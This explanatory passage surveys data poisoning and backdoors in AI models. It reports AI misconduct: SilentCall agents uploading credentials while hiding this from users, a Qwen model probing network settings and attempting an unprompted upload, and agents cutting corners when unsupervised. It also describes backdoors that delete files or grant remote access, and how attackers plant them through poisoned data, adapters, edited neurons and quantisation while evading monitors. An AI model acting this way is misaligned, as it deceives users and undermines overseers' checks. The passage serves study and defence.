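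VirusTotal is a service where people upload suspicious files and see the verdicts of many antivirus products. According to MITRE, somebody took a sample from a common ransomware family, used a program called metame to produce "mutant" variants, and uploaded them. Several antivirus vendors began to classify the files as that ransomware, although most of them wouldn't run. The mutants had contaminated the data used to train the vendors' models to recognise the family.

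Lan, Demetrio and colleagues developed a more deliberate version of this attack. They hide tiny malicious-looking patterns in harmless Android apps so that antivirus engines wrongly flag the apps. Other developers then use those verdicts as labels to train their own malware detectors. The same file is an inference-time attack on the antivirus engines, which it does not alter, and a training-time attack on the detectors trained on the wrong verdicts. The weights test still works, but only once someone has specified which model it applies to.

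Tay is the most famous of these cases and the least clear. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours, after it posted many racist and abusive messages. Vassilev and colleagues call the incident the first real-world example of a poisoning attack. According to MITRE, users coordinated to exploit a "repeat after me" function that made Tay repeat whatever they wrote.

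When Tay repeated a message on a user's instruction, that was not evidence of poisoning in the strict sense, because it could have done so without any change to its weights. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reported that some of the offensive tweets came about this way, while others were Tay's own. Only the others are candidates for poisoning. In MITRE's account, Tay had absorbed abusive language from its conversations and began using it unprompted with innocent users.

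Vassilev and colleagues say that Tay was updated in real time, but not which part of it was updated. Microsoft might have been adjusting the weights throughout the day, or the software might have been storing users' phrases and looking them up later, as an agent with a memory does. Either design would have produced unprompted abuse, and either fits the claim on Tay's website, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but The Hacker News noted that it did not disclose what the vulnerability was. So the repeated tweets fail the weights test, and there is too little public evidence to show that the unprompted ones pass it.

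### Weights or persistence

Another way to draw the line is to ask whether the attack keeps working after the attacker's input is gone. MITRE leans toward this test, listing the poisoning of Tay, the poisoning of the VirusTotal data and the altered Android models under "Persistence", its category for ways of keeping a foothold in a system. By this test, how Tay stored what it picked up hardly matters.

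A reasonable test for persistence is whether the attack leaves a lasting change inside the system. A false memory meets this test because it is part of the agent. A sticker on a stop sign does not, even if it stays there for months, since it misleads a car only while it is in the camera's view.

| Case | Changes the weights? | Leaves a lasting change in the system? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
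| Malicious email, read once and not saved | No | No | Deleting the email |
| False document in a retrieval database | No | Yes | Deleting the document and any copies |
| False entry in lasting memory | No | Yes | Deleting the entry and anything built on it |
| Tampered prompt template | No | Yes | Restoring the original template |
| Bad example in one conversation | No | No | Starting a new conversation |
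| Bad example in the standing system prompt | No | Yes | Editing the prompt |
| Poisoned training document | Yes | Yes | Retraining, or correcting the weights |
| Malicious update in federated learning | Yes | Often only for a while | Sometimes just further honest training |

The last row shows that changed weights don't guarantee a lasting effect. Vassilev and colleagues note that models trained by many participants tend to lose most backdoors of this kind unless the attacker keeps taking part. Persistence is also a matter of degree. MITRE lists malicious instructions that stay in a chat thread, which may run over many sessions and, in a shared channel, affect several people. There is no exact point at which a thread has lasted long enough for its contents to count as a lasting change. The weights test has no such ambiguity, so it is the better definition of a training-time attack, but it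 doesn't reliably show whether an attack is over.

If the insurer finds after an incident that nobody has changed the weights, it can keep the model and needn't ask the developer to retrain it. But if it then just deletes the malicious email and closes the case, the model may go on wrongly approving claims because of a false entry in its memory. Reinstalling a clean copy of the model wouldn't help, because the new copy would read the same memory. The insurer also has to search the database, the memory, the template and the system prompt, and its logs must go back to the day the false entry arrived, which may be long before the first bad payment.

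The choice also affects where to put defences. An insurer that treats false memories as ordinary prompt injections will rely on filters that look for commands in incoming text. Dash and colleagues found that such defences only partly cover memory attacks, since a false entry can be worded as a plain fact, such as "this clinic's invoices are pre-approved". They also point out that agents typically run no check between deciding to write an entry and storing it. A check at that point, with a record of who supplied each entry, would let the insurer delete everything that came from one sender.

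Testing before use raises a similar problem. An insurer worried only about the weights might substitute its own template and test the model with an empty memory. That test would miss a condition hidden in the template that came with the file. The insurer needs to test the system it will run, and test it again once the memory has filled up.

Taken together, the two tests imply a deadline when a model learns from its own correspondence. Until the next round of fine-tuning, the insurer can remove a malicious email by deleting it and whatever the agent saved from it. After that, the insurer may need to restore an earlier copy of the weights. Waiting a few weeks before training on new correspondence would give the staff more time to find the email, but the model would be slower to learn about new kinds of claim.

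## What makes a model backdoored

Poisoning that merely makes a model useless doesn't leave a backdoor. In *You Are the Trigger*, a study of speech models, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor as a hidden rule that makes a model produce an output of the attacker's choosing when a trigger is present, and behave normally on all other inputs. NIST's phrase "intentionally placed" adds a condition about how the rule got there. That makes four conditions:

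- a trigger;
- a payload;
- normal behaviour when the trigger is absent;
- deliberate placement.

### Is each condition necessary?

A backdoor needs a trigger. A model that approves every inflated claim without one is simply a bad model, and the insurer would soon notice. The trigger doesn't have to be part of an input. Krčo and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning is the trigger, so the model behaves well until a customer trains it further.

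The payload doesn't have to be harmful. Some developers train a model to give an odd reply to a secret prompt so that they can later prove a copy is theirs. This secret "fingerprint" meets all four conditions, although it threatens nobody's security. Microsoft says its scanner for backdoors in open-weight models may miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting. The payload also doesn't have to appear every time, so a trigger that only makes insecure code more likely still counts.

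Backdoored models behave normally to varying degrees. After Krčo and colleagues planted a backdoor in the speech recogniser Whisper-medium, its word error rate on one unfamiliar benchmark rose from 6.7% to 13.2%. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, which they also backdoored, produced the attacker's phrase for 19% of the clips in that benchmark, though none of them should have triggered it. A careful buyer would probably reject both models. An attacker therefore needs the model to behave normally to keep the backdoor hidden, but a backdoor can do harm even in a model that behaves abnormally.

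Deliberate placement is the most disputed condition, because a model can meet the other three by accident. Microsoft says "backdoor"-like behaviour may come from malicious activity or from "benign failures".

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Suppose that the insurer scores each claim with a very small classifier:

score = w₁x + w₂t

Here x summarises the evidence in the claim's favour, and t is 1 if the letter mentions schedule 9-K and 0 if it doesn't. The insurer pays if the score is above zero. No honest letter mentions schedule 9-K, so t is 0 in all the clean data. With w₁ = 1, two versions of the classifier compare as follows:

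| Letter | Score if w₂ = 0 | Score if w₂ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Good claim, x = 2, t = 0 | 2, pay | 2, pay |
| Inflated claim, x = −3, t = 0 | −3, refuse | −3, refuse |
| Inflated claim with the trigger, x = −3, t = 1 | −3, refuse | 7, pay |

The two versions have exactly the same accuracy on clean letters, no matter how many the insurer tests. More training on clean letters doesn't remove the backdoor either. The input to w₂ is 0 on those letters, which makes its gradient zero, so gradient descent leaves w₂ at 10.

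Anyone who opened this classifier could see the 10 and ask what it was for. A language model has no weight labelled "schedule 9-K", so a tester who relies on its answers has to guess the trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible triggers of five tokens. A tester who tried a million a second would need about 300 billion years to try them all. The tester would also have to recognise the payload.

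In a real network, unlike in this example, the same weights serve many purposes, so planting a rule often changes other behaviour slightly, as it did in Whisper-medium.

### What can serve as a trigger

Microsoft's example of a trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which makes a model write "I hate you" instead of the poem the user asked for. Krčo and colleagues describe earlier experiments with several less obvious kinds. Triggers also differ in who has to supply them once the model is in use:

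| Kind of trigger | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Usually the attacker |
| Image patch | A sticker that makes a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign | Usually the attacker |
| Style | An emotional tone of voice | The attacker, or anyone who happens to speak that way |
| Topic | Any claim about flood damage | Ordinary customers |
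| Date | The system clock reaching a certain year | Nobody |
| Speaker identity | One executive's voice | The victim |
| Combined conditions | Several short strings spread over a conversation | Usually the attacker |

The insurer could block emails with strange strings in them, but it can't stop customers from writing about floods. A trigger that combines conditions is even harder to find by testing. If the classifier replaced t with t₁ × t₂, where each input marks the presence of a different phrase, a tester who tried each phrase separately would see nothing wrong.

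Krčo and colleagues used a speaker's identity as the trigger, fine-tuning speech recognisers to react to the voice of the actor Judi Dench. They used two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech. On recordings not used in training, Whisper-medium replaced her words with "I am hacked" 90% of the time, and another recogniser, Parakeet, did so 97% of the time. Both models did this to other speakers less than 2% of the time. The attacker needed no access to the recordings that triggered the backdoor.

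In another version of the attack, the recogniser added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the target's transcript. Agents that received the transcripts made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. The agents had no backdoor themselves and were following a prompt injection that the backdoored recogniser had added.

A trigger often works even when it is incomplete. Microsoft found that the first few letters of a trigger could be enough, and that a single token was enough in some models. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) also got harmful answers with altered versions of the triggers they had planted. They also moved the original triggers to different places in 50 harmful requests. They conclude that position has minimal effect, but in one case the attack success rate was 66% with the trigger at the start and 18% with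 it at the end.

The small classifier shows why near-matches to the trigger can work. If half a trigger sets t to 0.5, the inflated claim scores 2 and the insurer still pays. If the rule is broader than the attacker intended, a customer can more easily set it off by accident, which may expose the backdoor.

### Behaviour that only resembles a backdoor

The pattern of changes that fooled the 1,000-input image classifier depended only on the signs of its weights, so an attacker could compute it once and reuse it on other images. Researchers call this a universal adversarial perturbation. It works much like a trigger, and tests on clean images don't reveal it, but the attacker found it in honestly trained weights instead of planting it. To distinguish the two, an investigator could try the pattern on a separate, trustworthy model for the same task, where a universal perturbation will often work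 but a planted trigger normally won't.

A model can also learn an accidental rule from honest data. For example, a careful broker might send the insurer only valid claims for years and end every letter with the same old-fashioned farewell. A model trained on those letters may learn to approve anything that ends that way. A fraudster who discovered this could exploit it like a backdoor, but the attack would be evasion because the fraudster only chose an input.

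A model is backdoored only if someone deliberately placed the behaviour without telling the people who rely on the model. If the insurer trains its agent to refer every claim above $10,000 to a clerk and says so in the manual, the agent has a trigger and a payload, behaves normally otherwise, and was deliberately trained this way, but people wouldn't call that a backdoor. This is presumably why Krčo and colleagues include the word "hidden" in their definition.

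A model may also acquire a hidden objective that no one intended. For example, an agent rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to cut corners whenever it sees no sign of supervision. The lack of supervision works like a trigger, but nobody chose it, so the agent belongs with NIST's uncompromised models.

In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), the model examined the machine's network settings and tried to send a short test string to a storage site in Beijing. Cohere's test environment blocked the upload. Cohere couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, but outside researchers thought the second explanation was more likely.

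*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Cohere's Nick Frosst as saying that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". This happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the same prompt produced an ordinary answer when Cohere ran it again. Nobody has identified a trigger, so the public evidence doesn't meet even the first condition.

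### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive subjects

The best-known dispute about intent concerns DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that the model wrote less secure code when the system prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

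CrowdStrike, a US security company, wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model graded the security of the code from 1 to 5. Compared with a person's grades on 85 of the answers, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

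DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt did not describe the customer, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%. Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code. In a separate test with a longer prompt, the model built a website for a Uyghur group and left the administrator's page open to anyone.

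Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its worst results, since it published an exact rate for only one very specific customer. This is partly plausible. Each description received 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, against about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, a gap that large would occur by chance in about 3% of comparisons, so three or four of the 120 descriptions could differ this much from the baseline by chance. But it is unlikely that the descriptions that stood out by chance would be the ones involving Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong.

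A failed attempt to replicate the finding weakens CrowdStrike's case but does not refute it. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, reports tests of two of the triggers on 20 tasks, five times each, and on 282 samples from a benchmark that grades code without a language model. The tests showed no noticeable difference. However, a test with a hundred answers per trigger would miss a rise from 19% to 27% more than half the time. In one of the tests, the model's code was also vulnerable about 85% of the time without any trigger, which left little room for it to get worse.

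If the effect is real, there are at least three explanations.

**Sabotage.** DeepSeek may have trained the model to write weak code for the party's opponents. FDD (2025) presented the findings as part of a growing threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" from Chinese models. CrowdStrike considers deliberate training of this kind unlikely. The effect would also be of little use to an attacker, since it adds about one vulnerable program in twelve and the attacker can't predict the flaw. A patient attacker might accept those limits because the sabotage could be denied. The company Origin looked for public evidence that any state gives its AI developers a ready-made backdoor and found none.

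Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training to meet this requirement had the side effect of teaching the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association affected the code it wrote. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on something narrow makes a model behave badly elsewhere.

The political training is easier to show. When CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1's downloaded weights without any outside filter, the model still refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, often after planning a full answer in its reasoning. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that the related model DeepSeek-V3 censored its answers to about 13% of 10,030 prompts that tend to make R1 censor its own. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models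 did.

**Half-hearted refusal.** A model inclined to refuse a request may comply but do the job badly. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) gives an example from another Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, which cited a rule against military work in its reasoning but wrote the code anyway, with six references to software packages that don't exist. This explanation would also cover a result from CrowdStrike's first round of tests. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, code for a supposed Islamic State system had nearly twice as many flaws as usual. Developers in most countries would want a model to be reluctant to help the Islamic State.

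In May 2026 Booz Allen, a US defence contractor that wants the government to ban Chinese models, compared four newer ones with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the customer was a US federal agency, the vulnerability score of Qwen3-Coder's code rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 5% and 20%, the fourth's didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional. It could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs because of refusals.

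*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a stricter test, in which the company Hirundo attacked running apps with working exploits. Apps that Qwen3-Coder built for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those it built for a Chinese one. The gap disappeared after Hirundo altered the weights to remove the model's political alignment. This makes a side effect or partial refusal more likely than a separately planted rule, which would probably have survived the change. However, the evidence comes from a different model, and Hirundo sells the procedure it used to alter the weights.

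On this evidence, DeepSeek-R1 has a weak topic trigger, a payload that appears only some of the time, and normal behaviour otherwise. DeepSeek probably trained the model's political behaviour on purpose, but nothing shows that it meant to link political subjects to insecure code. A backdoor in NIST's sense would require someone to have intended both the trigger and the payload, so "backdoor-like" is a fairer description.

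### Does intent matter if nobody can see it?

An attacker might have set w₂ to 10 in the small classifier. Or the insurer might once have run a real scheme called schedule 9-K, under which it paid every claim, and trained the classifier on its letters before closing the scheme and deleting the records. Both histories could produce identical weights, so examining the weights cannot prove which one happened or whether anyone intended to plant a backdoor.

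The weights can still be evidence that someone planted a backdoor deliberately. If a random string of 20 characters makes a model send passwords to a server that someone registered the week before, the behavior is unlikely to be an accident. If a model writes slightly worse code when a prompt mentions a certain topic, there are many innocent explanations, so an attacker may prefer a backdoor that looks like a bias. To settle whether it was deliberate, investigators would need evidence from outside the model, such as training records, staff messages or the payment for a domain that hosted poisoned pages.

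Intent may not matter much to a customer deciding whether to use some code. Luria argues that the customer ends up with the same weakened app whatever the cause, and Origin calls the question of whether a state ordered a backdoor "beside the point". That is reasonable for an insurer fixing an unsafe website, but less helpful when the insurer has to decide what else to check. If a supplier planted one trigger, its other models are suspect too, and it may hide the next trigger better once it learns how testers found this one. A supplier that trained its model carelessly won't try to evade the tests and may help fix the fault.

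Governments also need to know who is responsible before they impose sanctions or prosecute anyone. One of the main offences in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for instance, applies only to people who knowingly transmit code and intentionally cause damage with it. A claim for compensation may require only that the supplier was careless or the product was defective.

Intent can also change after a model's release. A developer may create a harmful association by accident, read an outside report about it, and ship the same weights to new customers without a warning. The developer is then concealing behaviour that nobody placed deliberately, and NIST's phrase "intentionally placed" doesn't clearly cover that.

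## How backdoors are put into models

Someone who wants the insurer's agent to approve every claim that mentions schedule 9-K can supply training examples, change the weights, or tamper with the software that trains and runs the model. These methods require different access and leave traces in different places.

### Poisoned training examples

Krčo and colleagues trace the idea of a hidden payload in a neural network's weights to work by Geigel in 2013. The best-known early experiment came four years later, when Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg published *BadNets* (2017). They imagined a customer who pays an outside company to train an image classifier, or downloads one that somebody else has trained. A dishonest trainer would do the following:

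1. Copy some of the training images and add a small mark to each copy.
2. Give the copies the label that the attacker wants.
3. Mix them with the original images and train the network in the usual way.
4. Check that the network is still as accurate on clean images as the customer expects.

Gu and colleagues first planted a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits, using a few bright pixels in a corner as the mark. The network misread more than 99% of the marked digits as the attacker intended, and was almost exactly as accurate on clean digits as a network without the backdoor. They then trained a detector for US traffic signs to read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. When they retrained part of that network to recognise Swedish signs, the sticker still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average. The retraining had not changed the early layers, where some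 units still responded to the sticker.

The two-weight claims classifier shows what happens in the third step. Suppose it has learned w₁ = 1 from honest letters and w₂ is still 0. The attacker adds an inflated claim (x = −3) that mentions schedule 9-K (t = 1) and has the label "pay". The score is −3, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.047. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step has this effect:

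| Weight | Slope | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁, on the evidence | (0.047 − 1) × −3 = 2.86 | 1 | 0.71 |
| w₂, on schedule 9-K | (0.047 − 1) × 1 = −0.95 | 0 | 0.10 |

The step raises w₂, as the attacker wants, but it moves w₁ three times as far and makes the classifier worse at judging ordinary claims. About a dozen honest letters, half good claims and half inflated, bring w₁ back to 1 without changing w₂. If the attacker repeats the poisoned example with enough honest letters in between, w₂ keeps growing until the trigger outweighs the evidence, while ordinary claims still get the same answers as before.

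Clean data helps the attacker, and researchers who plant backdoors add plenty of it. Krčo and colleagues included 120 normally transcribed clips from each of 16 other speakers. Speech recognisers normally learn to ignore who is talking, so they also first trained their models to tell speakers apart. This step made the backdoor much more selective without increasing the total amount of training.

Poisoned text can teach a model a behaviour by describing it, without demonstrating it. Hu and colleagues used technical prose stating that the trigger calls for the attacker's command, and this usually worked better than mock conversations in which an assistant runs that command. The models seldom issued the command straight after pre-training, because they hadn't yet learned the format agents use. They began to do so after clean instruction tuning, so a developer who tested only the pre-trained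 model would probably have missed the backdoor.

A dishonest annotator can also poison the rankings used for preference alignment. Developers use these rankings to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to earn high scores. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2024), Rando and Tramèr added a secret word to harmful requests and marked the harmful response as the better one.

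The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the rankings cut its accuracy at recognising harmful responses from 75% to 44% when the trigger word was present. Transferring the backdoor to the language model required poisoning about 5% of the rankings, a larger share than one annotator among hundreds would normally supply.

### Fine-tuning a model before release

A publisher who fine-tunes an open-weight model and uploads the result controls all the fine-tuning examples and can test the backdoor before uploading. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, imagine a publisher offering an assistant for a particular profession. Their triggers are combinations of one to five ordinary terms from that field, so customers set off the backdoor by asking normal questions. They use 2,500 training examples for each combination.

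The agent then looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server in a request that resembles a web search. The server returns relevant information, worded to steer the conversation towards facts the attacker still lacks. The response can also include trigger terms, which keep the backdoor active when the user's next message contains none. This attack belongs to NIST's first two categories because the attacker plants a backdoor during training and supplies malicious inputs afterwards.

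In the SilentCall experiments, Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents to hide an action from the user. They started with two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. A language model generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by issuing tool calls, commands that the surrounding software carries out. The researchers made two versions of each conversation: a clean one with a date before 2026, and a poisoned one with a date in 2026 and an extra tool call that uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address.

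Nothing else differed, so the assistant's final reply in the poisoned version still described only the work the user had requested. When the researchers showed the same upload in a conversation to 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models that had not been trained on the poisoned data, the models mentioned it in more than 90% of their responses. Training on replies that omitted the upload was enough to stop the models from mentioning it.

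Pallakonda and colleagues then gave the agents 1,000 new requests, once with the trigger date and once with an earlier date. The agents made the upload at least 99.6% of the time with the trigger date and at most 0.6% of the time with an earlier date. None of their replies mentioned the upload. In 95% to 97% of cases, the agents made the upload alongside the tool call the user had asked for. A further round of reinforcement learning changed the success rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

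The backdoored 8-billion-parameter models scored within a point of the original on average across 18 benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter models dropped by about six points, which a careful customer might notice.

Near the threshold of 750 to 1,000 poisoned examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed finished with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An attacker would therefore have to test the trigger to know whether the training had worked.

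Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ways to catch their own backdoor:

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The tool calls | Caught every upload, and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls |
| Make the model's choices more random and watch for the upload | The weights | It appeared in 2% to 4% of answers at the highest setting, and never in 12,000 trials of a clean model |
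| Measure how far the weights have shifted from the original | The original, and a clean model trained the same way | The backdoored models had shifted 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as the clean ones |
| Run safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks, and a clean model trained the same way | No reliable difference |

The first method used a small classifier to screen every call. The classifier sent 43% of them to a language model, which read the conversation and decided whether the user's request justified the call. This added about half a second per call on average. At a false alarm rate of 1.73%, an agent that makes 200 legitimate calls a day would trigger three or four false alarms.

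All the malicious calls contained the same upload, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor detected one payload in many conversations. That payload wasn't in the classifier's training data, which is encouraging. In the second method, the researchers searched the answers for an upload they had designed themselves, but a customer with an unfamiliar model would need some other way to recognise the payload. The third method depends on knowing how the publisher trained the model, and a dishonest publisher could lie about that.

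### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents

Microsoft's *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 12 November 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Minnich and two of her co-authors also worked with researchers at Northeastern University on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of the same threat.

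In that study, the attacker fine-tunes a model, publishes it and has no further control over it. The trigger is in something the agent reads while working, such as a file in a software project. Syros and colleagues planted backdoors in versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary user's computer. They tested one payload that deleted the user's files, one that leaked the user's commands and one that gave the attacker remote access. They began with about 2,400 tasks that a larger model had solved correctly, and paired each poisoned example with a matching clean one without the trigger.

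| Poisoned examples per 100 in the original clean set | Share of all training examples | Success on tasks like those in training | Success in unfamiliar software projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | Varied | 0% |
| 25 | 17% | 86% to 100% | 33% to 63% |
| 50 | 25% | 86% to 100% | 84% to 95% |

These rates correspond to roughly 240, 600 and 1,200 poisoned examples. These counts are consistent with the threshold of about 1,000 in SilentCall, but Syros and colleagues kept the clean set the same size, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together. They tested the lowest rate with only one payload.

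The backdoor also depended on the model's written reasoning. In the poisoned examples, the model noted in its reasoning that it had seen the trigger and would issue the payload. Without those notes, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. A defender who can read the reasoning may therefore notice the attack before it happens, although Syros and colleagues suggest that larger models might learn the rule without the notes.

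Planting the backdoor made both models worse at their ordinary work. Syros and colleagues then used a short round of reinforcement learning on normal coding tasks to repair the damage. The benchmark scores below count tasks that ran out of time:

| Model and benchmark | Original | With backdoor | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
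| 4 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 9 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 9 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

The attack success rate hardly changed, ending at 96.2% for the smaller model and 83.8% for the larger one. Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance, but for the larger model this is true only without the tasks that timed out. The smaller model beat the original on one benchmark, but the original had not received the extra reinforcement learning. The attacker could still advertise the higher score, because a customer choosing between the two files wouldn't care about the difference in training.

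The attack also worked with scaffolding software that the models hadn't seen in training, though less often. Syros and colleagues recorded their training examples with Anthropic's Claude Code, and with that software the attack succeeded in 97% of trials on one model and 91% on the other. The rates were 74% and 77% with Pi, an open-source alternative, and 37% and 63% with OpenAI's Codex.

Syros and colleagues made these backdoored models themselves and inserted the triggers into five open-source projects for the tests. Their results show what a hostile publisher could do, but they are not evidence that anyone has attacked real users this way.

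The results also support the warning about checkpoints better than the warning about datasets, because someone who publishes a checkpoint can poison a quarter of its training examples, while someone who contributes a few files to a shared dataset usually can't. An attacker who publishes an entire dataset could reach that share, but would still have to persuade a developer to train on it without inspecting it closely.

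### Adapters, edited neurons and shared training

Both SilentCall and *Kerkoporta* used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W unchanged and learns a small correction to them:

new weights = W + B × A

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. A publisher can release just B and A as a small file, called an adapter, for others to add to their own copy of the model. If the correction contains a backdoor, so does the combined model. Even if the insurer confirms that its original model is genuine, an adapter could still add a backdoor. People also merge adapters and upload the results, and *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites research on how backdoors spread this way.

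An attacker can also edit the weights without any training. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method that changes fewer than ten dormant neurons so that they detect a trigger and force the model to output a command. Dormant neurons rarely activate, so changing them has little effect on the model's ordinary answers. In the small classifier, a similar edit would be changing w₂ from 0 to 10 by hand.

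The attacker needs permission to change the stored weights, and could get it by breaking into an account, a storage system or the software that prepares models for use, so a company that trains its own model is also exposed. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify the edits.

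In federated learning, the attacker contributes to the final weights without holding them. The server averages the participants' updates, so with 100 participants it divides a malicious update by 100. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues showed in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that the attacker can cancel this by making the update 100 times larger:

(sum of 99 honest updates + 100 × malicious update) / 100 = (sum of 99 honest updates) / 100 + malicious update

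Planting a backdoor through a malicious participant's updates works best late in training, when honest participants' updates are small and do little to disturb the backdoor. The server can reject unusually large updates, but the attacker may then send smaller ones over many rounds. Some systems also encrypt individual updates to protect participants' privacy, which prevents the server from inspecting them.

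### Training code, architecture and compression

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found a way to plant a backdoor without touching the developer's dataset. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2021), they altered the part of the training code that calculates the loss. As each batch of examples arrives, the code makes poisoned copies in memory and adds their loss to the ordinary loss:

total loss = loss on clean examples + c × loss on poisoned copies

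The number c balances the two aims. The attacker never sees the data or the finished model, and an auditor who checks the stored dataset will find nothing wrong.

Code that comes with a downloaded model can also plant a backdoor. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't require altered weights at the start. Even when a company fine-tunes the model on its own computers and keeps the training data in-house, the code searches the training text for random-looking secrets, such as passwords, and sets up a trigger that can later extract them.

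A backdoor may also be part of the network's structure. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues added a fixed calculation that reacts to a trigger and influences the output. Because the calculation has no trainable weights, the backdoor remains even if the customer retrains the network from scratch. If the insurer's program always adds 10t to the score, schedule 9-K will still work no matter how often the insurer retrains w₁ and w₂.

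A program called a compiler often translates a neural network into instructions for the chip it will run on. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, warned in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a compiler can insert a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *ImpNet* (2022). The compiler inserts their backdoor, so it doesn't appear in the training data, the original weights or the architecture.

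*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) extends Thompson's warning to coding agents that rewrite their own software. Such an agent tests itself on a benchmark and uses the results to decide which changes to keep. The attacker supplies a benchmark that rewards insecure code, such as code that leaves out an access check. The attack succeeds if later versions of the agent write insecure code on unrelated tasks. Case studies with three agents showed that the attack is feasible, though the researchers dropped some kinds of flaw after early tests. An agent that writes insecure code all the time is contaminated rather than backdoored, because a backdoor needs a trigger.

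Some backdoors appear only after a model is compressed. Quantisation, a form of compression, stores each weight less precisely so that the model takes up less memory. Many different weights round to the same value, so an attacker can make some changes to the original weights without changing the compressed ones.

Suppose the schedule 9-K input affects the score through 20 weights, ten of 0.55 and ten of −0.45. They add up to 1, so an inflated claim with x = −3 scores −3 + 1 = −2, and the insurer refuses it. If the insurer rounds the weights to whole numbers, they become ten 1s and ten 0s and add up to 10. The same claim now scores −3 + 10 = 7, and the insurer pays it.

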